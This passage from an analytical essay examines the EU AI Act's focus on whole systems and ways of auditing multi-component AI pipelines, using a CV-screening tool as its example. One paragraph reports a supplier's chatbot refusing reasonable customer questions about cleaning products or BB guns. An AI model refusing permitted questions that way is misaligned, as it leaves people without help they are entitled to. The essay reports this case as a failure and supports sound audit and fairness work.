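The conclusion concerns what the evidence must cover and leaves the method open. No article requires an end-to-end test, from the CV to the recruiter's screen. A provider could try to build its case from separate tests of the parser and the ranking model, a review of the cut-off, a trial with recruiters and an explanation of how errors pass from one component to the next.

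Article 9 requires providers to test high-risk *systems*, so a file with no test of the assembled tool is hard to defend. Aviation has a stricter principle. Davis and colleagues report that auditors there expect evidence at the same level as the fault, so a fault in the system calls for a test of the system. The AI Act doesn't explicitly adopt that principle, and an authority might accept component tests for a very simple pipeline.

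Model tests are still necessary. If the tool as a whole rejects too many older applicants, the provider has to find out whether the ranking model, the parser or the cut-off is responsible.

### Chapter V regulates models directly

The duties in Chapter V apply to models, so it looks like an exception to the Act's focus on whole systems. The provider of a general-purpose AI model must document how it trained and tested the model, give information about it to companies that build it into their systems, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. A model poses systemic risk if it could cause large-scale harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights or society, and the Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider of such a model must also reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure and evaluate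 it, including by trying to make it misbehave.

For the firm that supplies the hiring tool's language model, the model is therefore the right thing to examine. *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024), from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, points out that the rest of the Act takes a different approach, and that Chapter V's rules don't cover general-purpose AI systems.

Legislators wrote "model" in Chapter V, where they wanted to regulate models, so the word "system" in Chapter III's rules on high-risk AI is probably deliberate. A language model's compliance with Chapter V also cannot replace the assessment of a hiring tool built on it, because a team that evaluates the model for systemic risk has no reason to check whether it leaves nursing qualifications out of CV summaries.

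In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) argues that the Act still focuses too much on models. The Act defines systemic risk at the level of the model, but a system built on a model with systemic risk has little more than transparency duties unless the system is high-risk. Carey argues that a model's potential for systemic risk becomes real through the systems built on it. A popular chatbot could therefore affect elections or public debate without anyone having to assess it as a system.

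Carey accepts that high-risk systems have duties of their own, so this criticism doesn't apply to the hiring tool. It does show that the Act requires an examination of the whole system only in some areas, which leave out some systems that could do widespread harm. Carey also acknowledges that extending the duties could heavily burden smaller companies and diffuse responsibility for the risks.

Carey goes too far in claiming that any system containing a model with systemic risk necessarily takes on that risk. The hiring tool gives its language model one CV at a time and shows the result to one recruiter, which rules out much of the harm the model could cause elsewhere. How much of the risk remains depends on the other components, which is a reason to examine whole systems.

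The gap has narrowed somewhat since Carey wrote, because the Commission's draft guidelines could bring some general-purpose systems into the high-risk class. The July amendment also gave the AI Office exclusive supervision, with some exceptions, of AI systems when the system and its underlying general-purpose model come from the same corporate group. A single authority can then examine both. But the amendment didn't add a duty to assess such systems as a whole.

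### Systems outside the high-risk class

The Commission expects the vast majority of AI systems to face no requirements under the Act (paragraph 63 of its guidelines on the definition), and Mökander and colleagues read the 2021 proposal the same way. It is therefore an overstatement to present the argument for examining whole systems as a general consequence of Article 3(1).

Outside the high-risk class, a provider may still have to look at its whole system to know whether it is legal. For example, the new ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent can cover systems not intended for such images. Such a system is banned if its design, training, architecture, capabilities or user-facing functions make these images a foreseeable and reproducible outcome and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. According to the European Parliament and Council,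 safeguards can include training the model to refuse, as well as filters on prompts and outputs, restrictions on use and detection of abuse.

Two companies could therefore build image generators on the same model, and only the one without working filters would break the law. Testing the shared model would not show which company that was. The ban doesn't require a conformity assessment, so each company has to decide how to check its own system.

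### Providers that assess themselves

Another objection is that "auditing" is too grand a word, because most providers of Annex III systems will assess their own products. Among these systems, notified bodies currently have a role only for biometric ones, as recital 43 of the July amendment confirms. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) incorrectly says that notified bodies evaluate hiring, education and law-enforcement systems through external audits.

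Self-assessment doesn't change what the provider has to show, but it makes a gap less likely to be noticed. If the software company files its model test and little else, an authority may find out only later, perhaps after applicants complain.

The July amendment also lets small and mid-sized companies supply the Annex IV information in simplified form, on a template that the Commission has to create. If that template reduced the account of how components feed into each other to one line, many providers of hiring tools would have little reason to think about those connections. Companies can also scale quality management to their size, although the amended Article 17 requires the same level of protection.

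In 2021, Mökander and colleagues asked for stronger safeguards around internal checks and for verifiable criteria to replace the proposal's vague concepts. For instance, the proposal called for an "appropriate" level of accuracy without giving software companies a number to aim for.

### What the European standards cover so far

Harmonised standards are supposed to supply much of that detail. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, for standards in ten areas: risk management, data, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. It worded nearly all of these requests in terms of AI systems. It also asked the standards bodies to reflect how the requirements depend on one another and, where applicable, to include testing methods.

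In July, CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the quality management standard, which is still the only one ready. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission has reviewed it and cited it in the Official Journal. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* reports that the Commission cited this standard on 14 October.

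EN 18286, the first standard, sets requirements for organisations that provide AI systems, not for the models or systems themselves. The software company can use it to show that it has sound procedures for designing, documenting and controlling the product throughout its life. But a company with excellent procedures could still sell a tool whose parser loses half of people's work history.

The risk management standard addresses the question more directly. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft that went out for comment in May, covers the "risk management of AI systems" and repeats the Article 3(1) definition almost word for word. It requires the provider to start from the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse, identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and check that the controls work. Separate clauses cover test plans and testing in real-world conditions. A note to its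 definition of performance adds that providers evaluate performance in the system's context of use, which would be difficult to do with a model alone.

The same draft requires objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels. The software company would have to decide for itself how many qualified applicants its tool may wrongly reject, and justify the figure.

CEN-CENELEC's draft on logging, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in the same month. Luxembourg's government portal Portail Qualité lists 35 documents still under development in the responsible committee, though not all of them are standards for the Act. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided in October 2025 to skip the final formal vote on delayed standards that are received positively at the comment stage. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*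 (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Comments from that stage will go into the next version, so the first editions may appear with known weaknesses.

The Joint Research Centre's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* notes that the presumption of conformity applies to AI systems. The ranking model therefore could not obtain it separately. But until the standards on accuracy and robustness are finished, the software company has no officially recognised method for testing whether the assembled tool picks suitable applicants.

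## Why testing the parts separately is not enough

Good results for each component of the hiring tool leave much uncertain about whether the whole tool works, as simple arithmetic shows. But without a recognised method for testing the assembled tool, the software company might test each component separately and treat good results as proof that the whole tool works. This would be convenient because most available methods examine one component at a time.

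### Three components that are each right for 95% of applicants

Suppose the company tests the CV parser, the ranking model and the language model that writes the summaries on the same kind of applicants. It switches off the cut-off for the test, so that everyone gets a summary. Each component is right for 95% of applicants. Suppose also that a single error by any component spoils the result for that applicant, and that nothing else can go wrong. The accuracy of the whole tool then depends on whether the errors fall on the same people:

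| How the errors fall | Wrong results per 1,000 applicants | Whole tool right for |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the same people | 50 | 95% |
| Independently of each other | About 143 | 85.7% |
| Never on the same people | 150 | 85% |

The middle row comes from multiplying the scores (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95). This common shortcut assumes that a parser error doesn't change the chance of a ranking error, and there is little reason to expect this. A CV from someone in a rare profession might cause errors in all three components, while an unusual layout might cause them only in the parser.

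The component scores are identical in all three rows, so the company needs an end-to-end test to find out which row is true. It should also check who gets the wrong results. The top row has the fewest errors, but it may be the worst of the three if most of the 50 people with wrong results applied in French.

The range of possible accuracy widens as a pipeline gets longer. Ten components that are each right 95% of the time could make a tool that is right anywhere from 50% to 95% of the time, or about 60% if their errors are independent. The same calculation applies to an AI agent that takes ten steps without checking any of them.

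Even the lower limit holds only if nothing goes wrong between components. If the parser writes 3 April as 03/04 and the ranking model reads that as 4 March, the applicant's work history will be wrong even if both components pass their own tests.

Language models can cause a similar mismatch. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a 2025 analysis of AI supply chains, describes a shop that buys a customer-service chatbot built on another company's model. The model's safety mechanisms refuse questions about cleaning products or BB guns, even though these are reasonable questions to ask that shop. The model's developer may have intended these refusals, in which case a test against the developer's policy would not count them as errors. In the hiring pipeline, the language model might similarly refuse to summarise the CV of a pest controller who works with poisons.

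### Two selection stages that pass separately and fail together

Fairness can get worse along a pipeline even if no component makes an obvious mistake. Suppose 1,000 people from group A and 1,000 from group B apply for jobs through the hiring tool. The cut-off removes some of them, and the recruiter invites some of the rest:

| Stage | Group A | Group B | B's rate divided by A's |
|---|---|---|---|
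| Cut-off | 600 of 1,000 (60%) | 510 of 1,000 (51%) | 0.85 |
| Recruiter | 360 of 600 (60%) | 260 of 510 (51%) | 0.85 |
| Both together | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 260 of 1,000 (26%) | 0.72 |

The regulations of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024) set out a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, agencies generally see evidence of adverse impact when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths (0.8) of the highest group's rate. Each stage in the example meets the rule, but the whole process fails it.

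The four-fifths rule is not in the AI Act, and its future in the United States is doubtful. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded in June that the guidelines containing it rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw them. The arithmetic holds even if the rule is withdrawn, and any other fixed ratio would raise the same problem.

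The American guidelines do at least start with the whole selection process. Under their "bottom line" provision, an employer usually has to examine the components only if the total process shows an adverse impact. In this example, the employer would then find two stages that each meet the four-fifths rule, and would have to work out that together they produce the adverse impact.

AI auditors have borrowed the 0.8 threshold without the bottom-line provision. In *A Framework for Auditing Multilevel Models using Explainability Methods*, Bhaumik, Dey and Kayal (2022) present an audit designed partly to support conformity assessments under the proposed AI Act. It gives a model a green light on this measure if the ratio is above 0.8. They list IT systems and processes as other things to audit but don't cover them. A company that applied their threshold to each stage in the example would get two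 green lights.

The multiplication works only because the recruiter's rates are measured among people who reached the recruiter. Suppose the company had instead shown the recruiter all 2,000 applicants in a separate trial, and the recruiter had chosen the same 60% of group A and 51% of group B. Those chosen might include everyone the cut-off removes, or only people it keeps. Between 200 and 600 applicants from group A could therefore pass both stages, and between 20 and 510 from group B. Group B's overall rate could be anywhere from about a thirtieth of group A's to two and a half times as high.

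*Fair Pipelines* (Bower, Kitchen and colleagues, 2017) proves the multiplication rule for qualified applicants in a process with an interview stage and a hiring stage. The proof also assumes that both stages are judged by how they treat people who are qualified for the *job*, which is a harder condition to meet. An interview stage that is fair to people with good CVs may not meet it, because some people have the right skills but never learned to write a good CV.

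For example, 100 people from each group apply, and all of them could do the job well. In group A, 80 have good CVs, but in group B only 60 do. The tool passes everyone with a good CV, and the recruiter then hires half of those who pass from each group. The tool and the recruiter each apply the same rule to both groups, but 40 people from group A get jobs and only 30 from group B.

### Fair algorithms that combine unfairly

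The best-known theoretical work on this problem is *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018). It mostly uses a definition called individual fairness, under which similar people must have similar chances of a positive outcome. For a given task, each pair of people has a distance between 0 and 1 that reflects how differently suited they are to it. An algorithm is fair if, for every pair, the two people's chances differ by no more than that distance.

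Their main theorem concerns tasks that compete for the same person. Suppose a website can show each visitor one advertisement, either for a job or for groceries, and the grocery company wins whenever both bid. Two visitors are equally suited to the job, so the employer bids for each 50% of the time. One of them is a new parent who buys a lot of groceries. The grocery company bids for the parent 60% of the time and for the other visitor 20% of the time, which is fair by the standards of selling groceries.

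The parent sees the job advertisement only if the grocery company doesn't bid and the employer does, which happens 20% of the time (0.4 × 0.5). The other visitor sees it 40% of the time (0.8 × 0.5), twice as often, even though the employer treats both visitors identically.

Dwork and Ilvento prove that for any two tasks whose criteria distinguish between people, whatever rule decides who wins, there are algorithms that are fair alone and unfair together. They don't prove how often this happens in real systems, but they expect it to be common and cite studies of uneven advertising. To avoid the problem, they suggest picking one of the two tasks at random and running only its algorithm. If the website picks by tossing a coin, each visitor sees the job advertisement 25% of the time, but the website shows fewer advertisements overall.

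They prove a similar result for people who need one success from several attempts, such as students applying to colleges. If one student has a 30% chance at each of two colleges that decide independently, and another has a 20% chance at each, their chances of getting into at least one are 51% and 36%, so a gap of 10 points grows to 15. The gap can also grow in the hiring pipeline, where an applicant has to pass every stage. If one applicant has a 90% chance of passing each of two independent stages, and another has an 80% chance, their chances of passing both are 81% and 64%, a gap of 17 points.

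The hiring pipeline is more complicated than these examples because a recruiter also compares applicants with each other. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) gives the example of a company that picks people for a team and later promotes the team's best performer. With good intentions, the company always puts members of a minority on a team with a more experienced mentor. Both the selection and the comparison within each team are fair, but people from the minority are rarely promoted because the mentor usually performs better.

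Dwork and colleagues show that there is no limit to how unfair a multi-stage process can be, even if it has only two stages and each passes a fairness test. A hiring tool could produce the same effect if it sent applicants to recruiters in batches and always put career changers in the batch with the strongest applicants.

Parts that look unfair when tested separately can also form a fair system, as Dwork and Ilvento show, so a bad result for one part doesn't prove that the whole is unfair.

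### Measurements of AI supply chains

These theorems show what can happen, and *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that measure two ways in which components affect what comes after them. The paper models a supply chain as a graph, where each point is a model or dataset and each arrow shows that one was used to make or run another. One of its examples closely resembles the hiring pipeline. A tool that reads scanned documents feeds a text extractor, which feeds a model that predicts candidates' quality, which feeds a hiring tool.

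The graph helps show why a developer at the end of a chain can miss a problem near the start. The developer usually knows which components feed its product directly, but may not know what feeds those components. For example, if two suppliers trained on overlapping data, the final model could be overconfident about the people in the overlap, and nobody downstream would know to check for it.

One experiment concerned how to explain a decision when each company in the chain can explain only its own component. To tell a rejected applicant what counted against them, the last company has to combine the partial explanations by multiplying the effects along the chain, so any errors multiply too. If three companies each overstate an effect by 10%, the combined explanation overstates it by 33%. Hopkins and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the error can grow exponentially with the length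 of the chain.

They then simulated chains of different lengths and widths using small neural networks and artificial data. For each of 100 inputs, they compared the combined explanation with one computed with access to the whole chain, repeating this 50 times. The two explanations differed more as the chain got longer or as more components fed into each step. A person who followed the combined explanation would also have needed to change more to get a different outcome. The networks were far simpler than commercial products, so the experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

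The other experiment tested how choices about a base model affect models built from it. Hopkins and colleagues trained models to distinguish water birds from land birds in photographs. They treated the background as a sensitive attribute, like gender in hiring, and penalised the base models to varying degrees for treating the backgrounds differently. They then fine-tuned the base models (trained them further on new data), again varying the fairness penalty. They trained more than 10,000 models altogether.

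The more strictly the base model was held to a fairness criterion, the more accuracy the fine-tuned model had to give up to be fair. The base model's criterion mattered more than the one used in fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models did not simply inherit the base model's fairness, and Hopkins and colleagues' theory shows that fine-tuning can undo it, though this makes the model worse at other goals. They stress that this is not a reason to avoid making base models fair, since leaving fairness out is also a choice with consequences.

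The fine-tuning changed only the last layer of each network, which limited how much it could correct what the base model had learned. Developers who retrain more of a model might be able to correct more. Still, a supplier's fairness test on its base model would be poor evidence about a version that the software company had fine-tuned to write CV summaries.

### When a later check repairs an earlier error

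A well-designed pipeline can catch some errors before they affect the final result, which the calculations so far have left out. Suppose the parser is right for only 90% of applicants. The company adds a program that compares the extracted fields with the original CV and catches four out of five errors, which a member of staff then corrects. The fields are now right for 98% of applicants, so the system meets a 95% target that the parser alone would miss.

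The check works only if it doesn't fail on the same CVs as the parser. A checking program built on the same text-reading software would probably misread the same documents. The check also has to come before the cut-off, because recruiters never see the applicants the cut-off removes.

Selection stages can offset each other in a similar way. In an example from Bower and colleagues, a company receives 90 applications from a majority group and 10 from a minority, all equally likely to be qualified. It interviews 15 people from the majority and 5 from the minority, so minority applicants are three times as likely to get an interview. If the company then hires majority interviewees at three times the rate of minority interviewees, the two effects cancel out and each group gets jobs in proportion to its applications. But if it interviews only one or two people from a group, it can hire no more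 than that, which limits how far the hiring stage can make up for the interview stage.

### What component tests are good for

Component tests help to locate faults, and Davis and colleagues still consider tests of the model useful as unit tests, the routine checks that programmers run on individual pieces of code. Component tests also usually take less work than end-to-end tests. The company can automatically check a parser against thousands of CVs whose fields staff have already typed in, and can rerun those checks within minutes after an update, whereas judging the final outcome may take an experienced recruiter's time for every applicant.

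End-to-end tests can also miss unfair treatment at a single stage. Suppose two similar applicants each have a 10% chance of passing the cut-off. If they pass, the recruiter invites one of them 90% of the time and the other 10% of the time. Their overall chances of an invitation are 9% and 1%, a gap of only 8 points, because most of the time neither reaches the recruiter. A test that allowed a 10-point gap would miss the recruiter's very unequal treatment. Dwork and colleagues think the overall figure may be the right one when screening and interviews follow each other closely, but it is a poor guide to whether the recruiter is fair.

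### When guarantees about parts carry over to the whole

Some conclusions about the whole do follow from component tests. If the connections between components work properly and each component is right for 95% of applicants, the three-part tool is right for at least 85%. A company that needs only 80% could stop testing there. One that needs 95% could allow the three components a total of 5% errors, for instance 1% for the parser and 2% for each model. These limits are sufficient however the errors overlap, although they may be stricter than necessary.

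The same approach works for selection rates. If group B's rate is at least 0.9 times group A's at both stages, the overall ratio is at least 0.81. As before, the company has to measure the recruiter's rates among the people who actually reach the recruiter.

For these guarantees to hold, engineers have to specify each interface, meaning what one component may send to the next and in what form. The parser's specification might require dates with the month written out and a warning whenever a field is uncertain. The ranking model's test then has to cover everything the specification allows, including the warnings. The guarantees no longer hold if the applicant pool changes, for example because the employer starts recruiting in another country.

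Individual fairness carries over under narrower conditions. When people need only one success from several attempts, Dwork and Ilvento prove that adding another fair decision keeps the system fair if everyone already has at least a 50% chance of success and has at least a 50% chance in the new decision too. When people must pass every one of several independent stages, similar algebra shows that the system stays fair if nobody has more than a 50% chance at any stage. That condition suits selective employers, but it limits only the gap in percentage points. If two people have 30% and 20% chances at each of two stages, their chances of passing both are 9% and 4%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 5, but the ratio of the lower chance to the higher falls from 0.67 to 0.44. The company has to decide which measure matters before it can say whether fairness has carried over.

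When the later stage compares people with each other, Dwork and colleagues propose designing the early stage to work with any of several scoring methods, which the later stage's designers list in advance. The early stage must give similar people similar chances of being placed in each kind of group, so that they face similar competition under any listed method. An employer can then switch to another method on the list without redesigning the screening. If recruiters had agreed to invite everyone who scored above 80 but began inviting only the best applicant in each batch, the guarantee would no longer apply.

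## How audits of whole systems are carried out

Auditors have no standard procedure for examining a complete AI system. In August 2026, Davis and colleagues published a review of the attempts so far, calling these attempts system integration audits. Such audits examine how the parts of an AI system work with each other, with the people and organisations around the system, or with other systems.

Aircraft makers have carried out such audits since the 1960s, and the audits are now mandatory for all aircraft. The method is not foolproof. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Davis and colleagues blame control software that went into service without adequate review and the pilots' lack of training in countering related errors. Inspecting the software alone would not have revealed the gap in training.

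### A review of 58 documents

Davis and colleagues searched six databases in November 2024 and added 77 documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. Few people who write about AI audits use the term "system integration", so the reviewers searched for AI audits in general and sorted the results by hand. They kept 58 documents that propose, conduct or review an audit and cover more than the model.

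| Finding | Share of the 58 documents |
|---|---|
| Use internal auditing | Nearly 75% |
| Assess technical performance | 69.0% |
| Propose an approach without applying an existing one | 65.5% |
| Concern healthcare | 34.5% |
| Concern hiring | 12.1% |
| Assess compatibility | 10.3% |
| Assess completeness | 8.6% |
| Assess oversight | 6.9% |
| Cite an established standard or certification | Under 5% |

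The reviewers treat compatibility, completeness and oversight as the qualities specific to integration. An auditor checking the hiring pipeline for compatibility would ask whether the parser and the ranking model use the same date format. For completeness, the auditor might ask whether the ranking model recognises degrees from every country that applicants come from. Oversight concerns who has the authority to overrule the tool and whether they can do so in practice. Only six documents assess compatibility, five assess completeness and four assess oversight.

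The 58 documents contain more than 28 approaches and assess 33 qualities, so their results are hard to compare. Since about two-thirds of them are proposals, there is also little evidence of how well the approaches work.

The figure for internal auditing is the least certain, because Davis and colleagues do not explain how they counted it and more than half of the documents do not specify the auditor. Davis and colleagues may have counted the roughly 74% of documents that do not involve an outside vendor, but an audit without a vendor is not necessarily internal.

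The review also cannot show how practice has changed since November 2024, and academic databases probably miss much of what companies do. It makes mistakes about the AI Act too. It swaps Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose AI models, and Article 3(66), which defines general-purpose AI systems. It also says that Chapter V sets expectations for companies that integrate models into systems and calls for quality management audits, but Chapter V regulates model providers, and the audits come from Annex VII. These mistakes don't affect the counts, but they make the review a poor guide to the law.

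### Three places where integration can fail

Davis and colleagues sort the audits by where the parts meet. Some audits examine the connections between components of a single system. For example, an auditor might check whether sending patient records to a diagnostic model introduces formatting errors that change its output. Developers often do this work because they have access to the data and the model. Errors within a single system usually move in one direction, from data to model to output, which makes them easier to trace.

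A system can also integrate poorly with its surroundings. An auditor might study how doctors use a diagnostic tool's recommendations when deciding which patients to treat first. In one reviewed document, Moreau and colleagues examined whether social workers changed their assessments of children's risk after seeing an algorithm's score. This work needs people who know the setting, and its methods include interviews, surveys and trials of realistic scenarios.

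The remaining place is between systems, as when a commercial language model summarises patient records and another system uses the summaries to predict risk. Davis and colleagues include cases where a company builds a general-purpose model into its product, so they would probably put the hiring pipeline's bought-in language model here, although the Act treats it as a component. Auditors mostly examined the original model and the finished product separately and rarely traced a fault from one to the other, partly because they lacked access to suppliers.

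### Few measures cover a whole system

An auditor who wants to test a whole system will find few ready-made measures. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025) collected 791 measures of fairness, privacy and other ethical qualities from 257 computing papers. In this collection, which is the source of the figures Davis and colleagues cite, 57% of the measures apply to the model and only 3%, or about 22, apply to the full system.

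Fifteen of the 22 whole-system measures concern sustainability, such as a system's total energy use, which leaves seven for everything else. A team that wanted to know whether its hiring tool was fair from CV to interview would probably have to design its own test.

It would also have to decide what result was acceptable. Only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting them. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm someone experienced.

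Their search covered papers up to August 2023, with some later additions, so newer measures are missing. Davis and Moon worked on both reviews, which makes the two less independent than they look.

### Audits that cover less than a system

Some published audits examine less than their descriptions suggest. According to Davis and colleagues, DeGrave and colleagues claim that their 2025 audit covers AI systems that identify melanoma, a skin cancer, but they report only measures of the model, such as the share of cancers it detects. Those measures can't show whether a doctor would notice a cancer that the model missed. The criticism may be slightly harsh, since the audit's title refers only to "classifiers", but a clinic could still mistake the results for evidence about the whole diagnostic process.

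Wilson and colleagues were more explicit about scope in their 2021 audit of the hiring platform Pymetrics. They audited one product and left out additional tools because of access problems. An employer that used the product together with those tools would have evidence about only the product, but would know what the audit had left out.

An audit with a limited scope becomes dangerous if a provider files the results as though they covered the whole system. If the software company filed results from Bhaumik and colleagues' model-only framework this way, nobody would have examined the parser, the cut-off or the recruiter's screen.

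### Auditing the developer, the model and the product

Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024), in *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, propose three linked audits, all by outside auditors:

1. **Governance audit.** Auditors examine the company that develops the model. They review its quality management, create a record of how it built the model, and map who is responsible for what. This requires access to staff and internal documents.
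2. **Model audit.** Auditors test the model before other companies build products on it. They measure how well it performs, how easily someone could extract its training data, and how it handles unexpected input. They need access to the model and the data.
3. **Application audit.** Auditors check that a product's purpose is legal and fits the uses that the model's developer intended. They then measure the product's effects on people, both before and after release. Ordinary access to the product is usually enough.

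Each audit supplies information for the others. Suppose the model audit finds that the language model often leaves out foreign qualifications when it summarises text. The application auditor would then test the hiring tool with CVs that contain such qualifications. If the problem appeared there too, the tool's logs would go to the model's developer, and the governance auditor would check whether the developer acted on them.

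The application audit's main weakness for a pipeline is that it may treat the product as a closed box. It could show that people with French CVs get fewer interviews without showing which component is responsible. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits of all developers of generative models but use application audits more selectively, although the application audit would matter most for a hiring tool under the AI Act.

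### Tracing errors with fault trees

Engineers use fault trees to work out which component could cause a bad result. They start with that result and work backwards through its possible causes, noting whether each could produce it alone or only in combination with another.

In a component fault tree, each component has its own small tree showing which errors can enter the component, what can go wrong inside, and which errors can come out. Engineers then join these trees along the connections between components. Davis and colleagues cite *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) as an example of using such trees to deal with errors that spread from one component to the next.

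For the hiring pipeline, with a program added to check the parser's work, part of the tree might look like this:

- **A qualified applicant never reaches the recruiter** if the cut-off is too high for the vacancy **or** the score is too low.
- **The score is too low** if the ranking model misjudges correct fields **or** receives wrong ones.
- **The ranking model receives wrong fields** if the parser misreads the CV **and** the checking program misses the mistake.

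The "and" in the last line tells the auditor to test whether the parser and the checking program fail on the same CVs.

Traditional fault trees deal with things that break, but a machine learning model can work as designed and still give a bad answer. Zeller's *Combining functional safety and SOTIF Analysis using Component Fault and Deficiency Trees* therefore extends the method to include weaknesses in the algorithms. A ranking model trained on data with few career changers would have such a weakness, even if its software had no bugs.

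A fault tree contains only the causes somebody thought of. It is a good way to choose tests, but the auditor still has to run them.

### A procedure tried on two projects

In *Pragmatic auditing*, Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues (2024) adapted a procedure for auditing ordinary information systems and tried it on two real projects. They refer to the AI Act as a proposal, so their work is not a guide to the final law, but it is a useful early example of an audit carried out in practice.

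In the planning phase, the auditors map the system onto its life cycle, which runs from defining the task, through managing the data and the model, to deployment. They choose which stages to examine and select questions for those stages from a European Commission checklist on trustworthy AI.

During fieldwork, auditors collect the developers' documents and, where they have access, query the system themselves. They check whether the system matches its specifications, then run their own tests for problems the developers may have overlooked. In the final report, they set the conditions for another audit, such as use in a new social context or a build-up of complaints.

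One pilot concerned a tool that recommends settings for a safety-related electric motor. The tool ranks the possible settings, and an engineer chooses one. The auditors found that the screen did not clearly show how uncertain the recommendations were and that nobody logged which settings the engineers chose.

The auditors recommended logging engineers' choices and running an experiment with the list in a different order to find out whether engineers relied too much on the ranking. If engineers kept choosing the top setting when a better one was further down, they would be following the list without judging the options, which a test of the model could not reveal. Benbouzid and colleagues report no results from such an experiment.

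The other pilot examined the vision module of GARMI, a robot that assists elderly people. The module monitors a patient's face during exercises so that the robot can stop if the patient seems to be in pain. The project was still at an early stage and had too few records about its data and models for a full audit. In the motor project, which was almost finished, some of the data and models were no longer accessible. Such records are hard to reconstruct later, so developers need to start keeping them early.

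Neither pilot covered a whole system. The auditors coloured the life-cycle map to distinguish the stages they had examined from those they had skipped or could not examine, so a reader could see the gaps at a glance.

### Automatic checks in the development process

Paul and Nandy turn Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, together with some related duties, into 43 pass-or-fail criteria. The criteria cover data sources, outputs, human oversight, robustness, risks and logs. Software checks the system against them before deployment, at release and during use, and stores each result with the article it concerns.

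Where the Act asks only for an "appropriate" level of something, the company has to choose a number. For resistance to attacks, Paul and Nandy use this rule:

required pass rate = the higher of (minimum for the field) and (documented pass rate − tolerated drop)

Suppose the documentation claims that a chatbot resists 95% of attacks, the company tolerates a drop of 3 percentage points, and the minimum for the field is 90%. The chatbot must then resist at least 92%. The number could still be wrong, but the company has to record where it came from, so an outsider can dispute it.

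They tested the criteria on two companies' systems. One was a high-risk chatbot that answered 12,000 queries a day using a collection of 84,000 documents. The automatic checks found the same eight issues as a manual audit, and several of them lay outside the model:

- Staff rebuilt the document collection every week without reassessing the chatbot. Over six weeks, the share of answers with invented content rose from 3.2% to 7.1% on a fixed set of 500 questions.
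- The chatbot's answers varied at random, but nobody logged the setting that controlled this. Two identical queries could produce contradictory advice, with no record to explain the difference.
- Staff reviewed only 50 of the 12,000 daily answers.
- Staff changed the chatbot's standing instructions three times in eight weeks without a compliance review.

The other system wrote marketing text, and the checks again matched the manual audit, with both finding four issues. The system's safety filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful text but let through 34% of claims that were technically true but deceptive. Paul and Nandy list three of the four issues under articles that apply only to high-risk systems, and this system was not high-risk. Only the fourth issue, a failure to mark the text as AI-generated, clearly breached the Act.

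For the chatbot, the automated audit took 18 hours of work and the manual audit took 72. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing failures the software had flagged. The comparison doesn't appear to include the time spent writing the criteria. It also uses the manual audit as the correct answer, so it cannot reveal problems that both audits missed. Two systems are a small sample, but the result suggests that a company could automate much of the routine evidence collection and repeat it with little work.

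### An audit of the hiring pipeline

An auditor could combine these methods to examine the hiring tool. Suppose the software company has so far tested only its ranking model on the 5,000 old applications and got good results.

The auditor first lists what the audit covers, including the tool's five components and the language model's instructions. The auditor also records what the audit leaves out, such as the interview scheduler, and why.

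The auditor then compares the list with the software actually running. They might find a small undocumented script that removes duplicate applications and sometimes deletes the application of one of two people who share a name. That person never receives a score, so no test of the ranking model would reveal the fault.

Next comes a map of the data flows, with possible faults at each connection:

| From | To | What passes | A fault to look for |
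|---|---|---|---|
| CV parser | Ranking model | Dates, job titles and degrees | The model treats a missing date as no experience |
| Ranking model | Cut-off rule | Scores | A new version gives lower scores, but the cut-off stays the same |
| Cut-off rule | Language model | Remaining applicants | The rule rejects anyone whose score is missing |
| Language model | Screen | Summaries | The screen hides everything after the third line |
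| Screen | Recruiter | An ordered list | Applicants with equal scores always appear alphabetically |
| Recruiter | Next version of the ranking model | Past decisions | The model learns from choices that its own ranking influenced |

The last row is easy to overlook because the data leave the tool and return months later. If recruiters mostly invite people at the top of the list, the data used to train the next model will make the old ranking look correct. The next model may even agree with recruiters more often, so the usual model test would record the problem as an improvement.

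The auditor can use the map and a fault tree to decide what to test first. The ranking model's existing results count as a component test, but the parser still needs one. To test the interfaces, the auditor sends awkward but realistic values from one component to the next and checks how the receiving component interprets them. Suppose a CV gives no end date for the applicant's current job. The parser correctly leaves the field blank, and the ranking model gives its usual score for a blank. Both components meet their specifications, but the system treats an applicant with eight years in the same job as having no experience.

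The end-to-end test uses original CV files, including scans and unusual layouts. Suppose the auditor collects 400 past CVs from people whom several experienced recruiters independently judged qualified. The tool rejects 20 of the 200 one-column CVs and 60 of the 200 two-column CVs.

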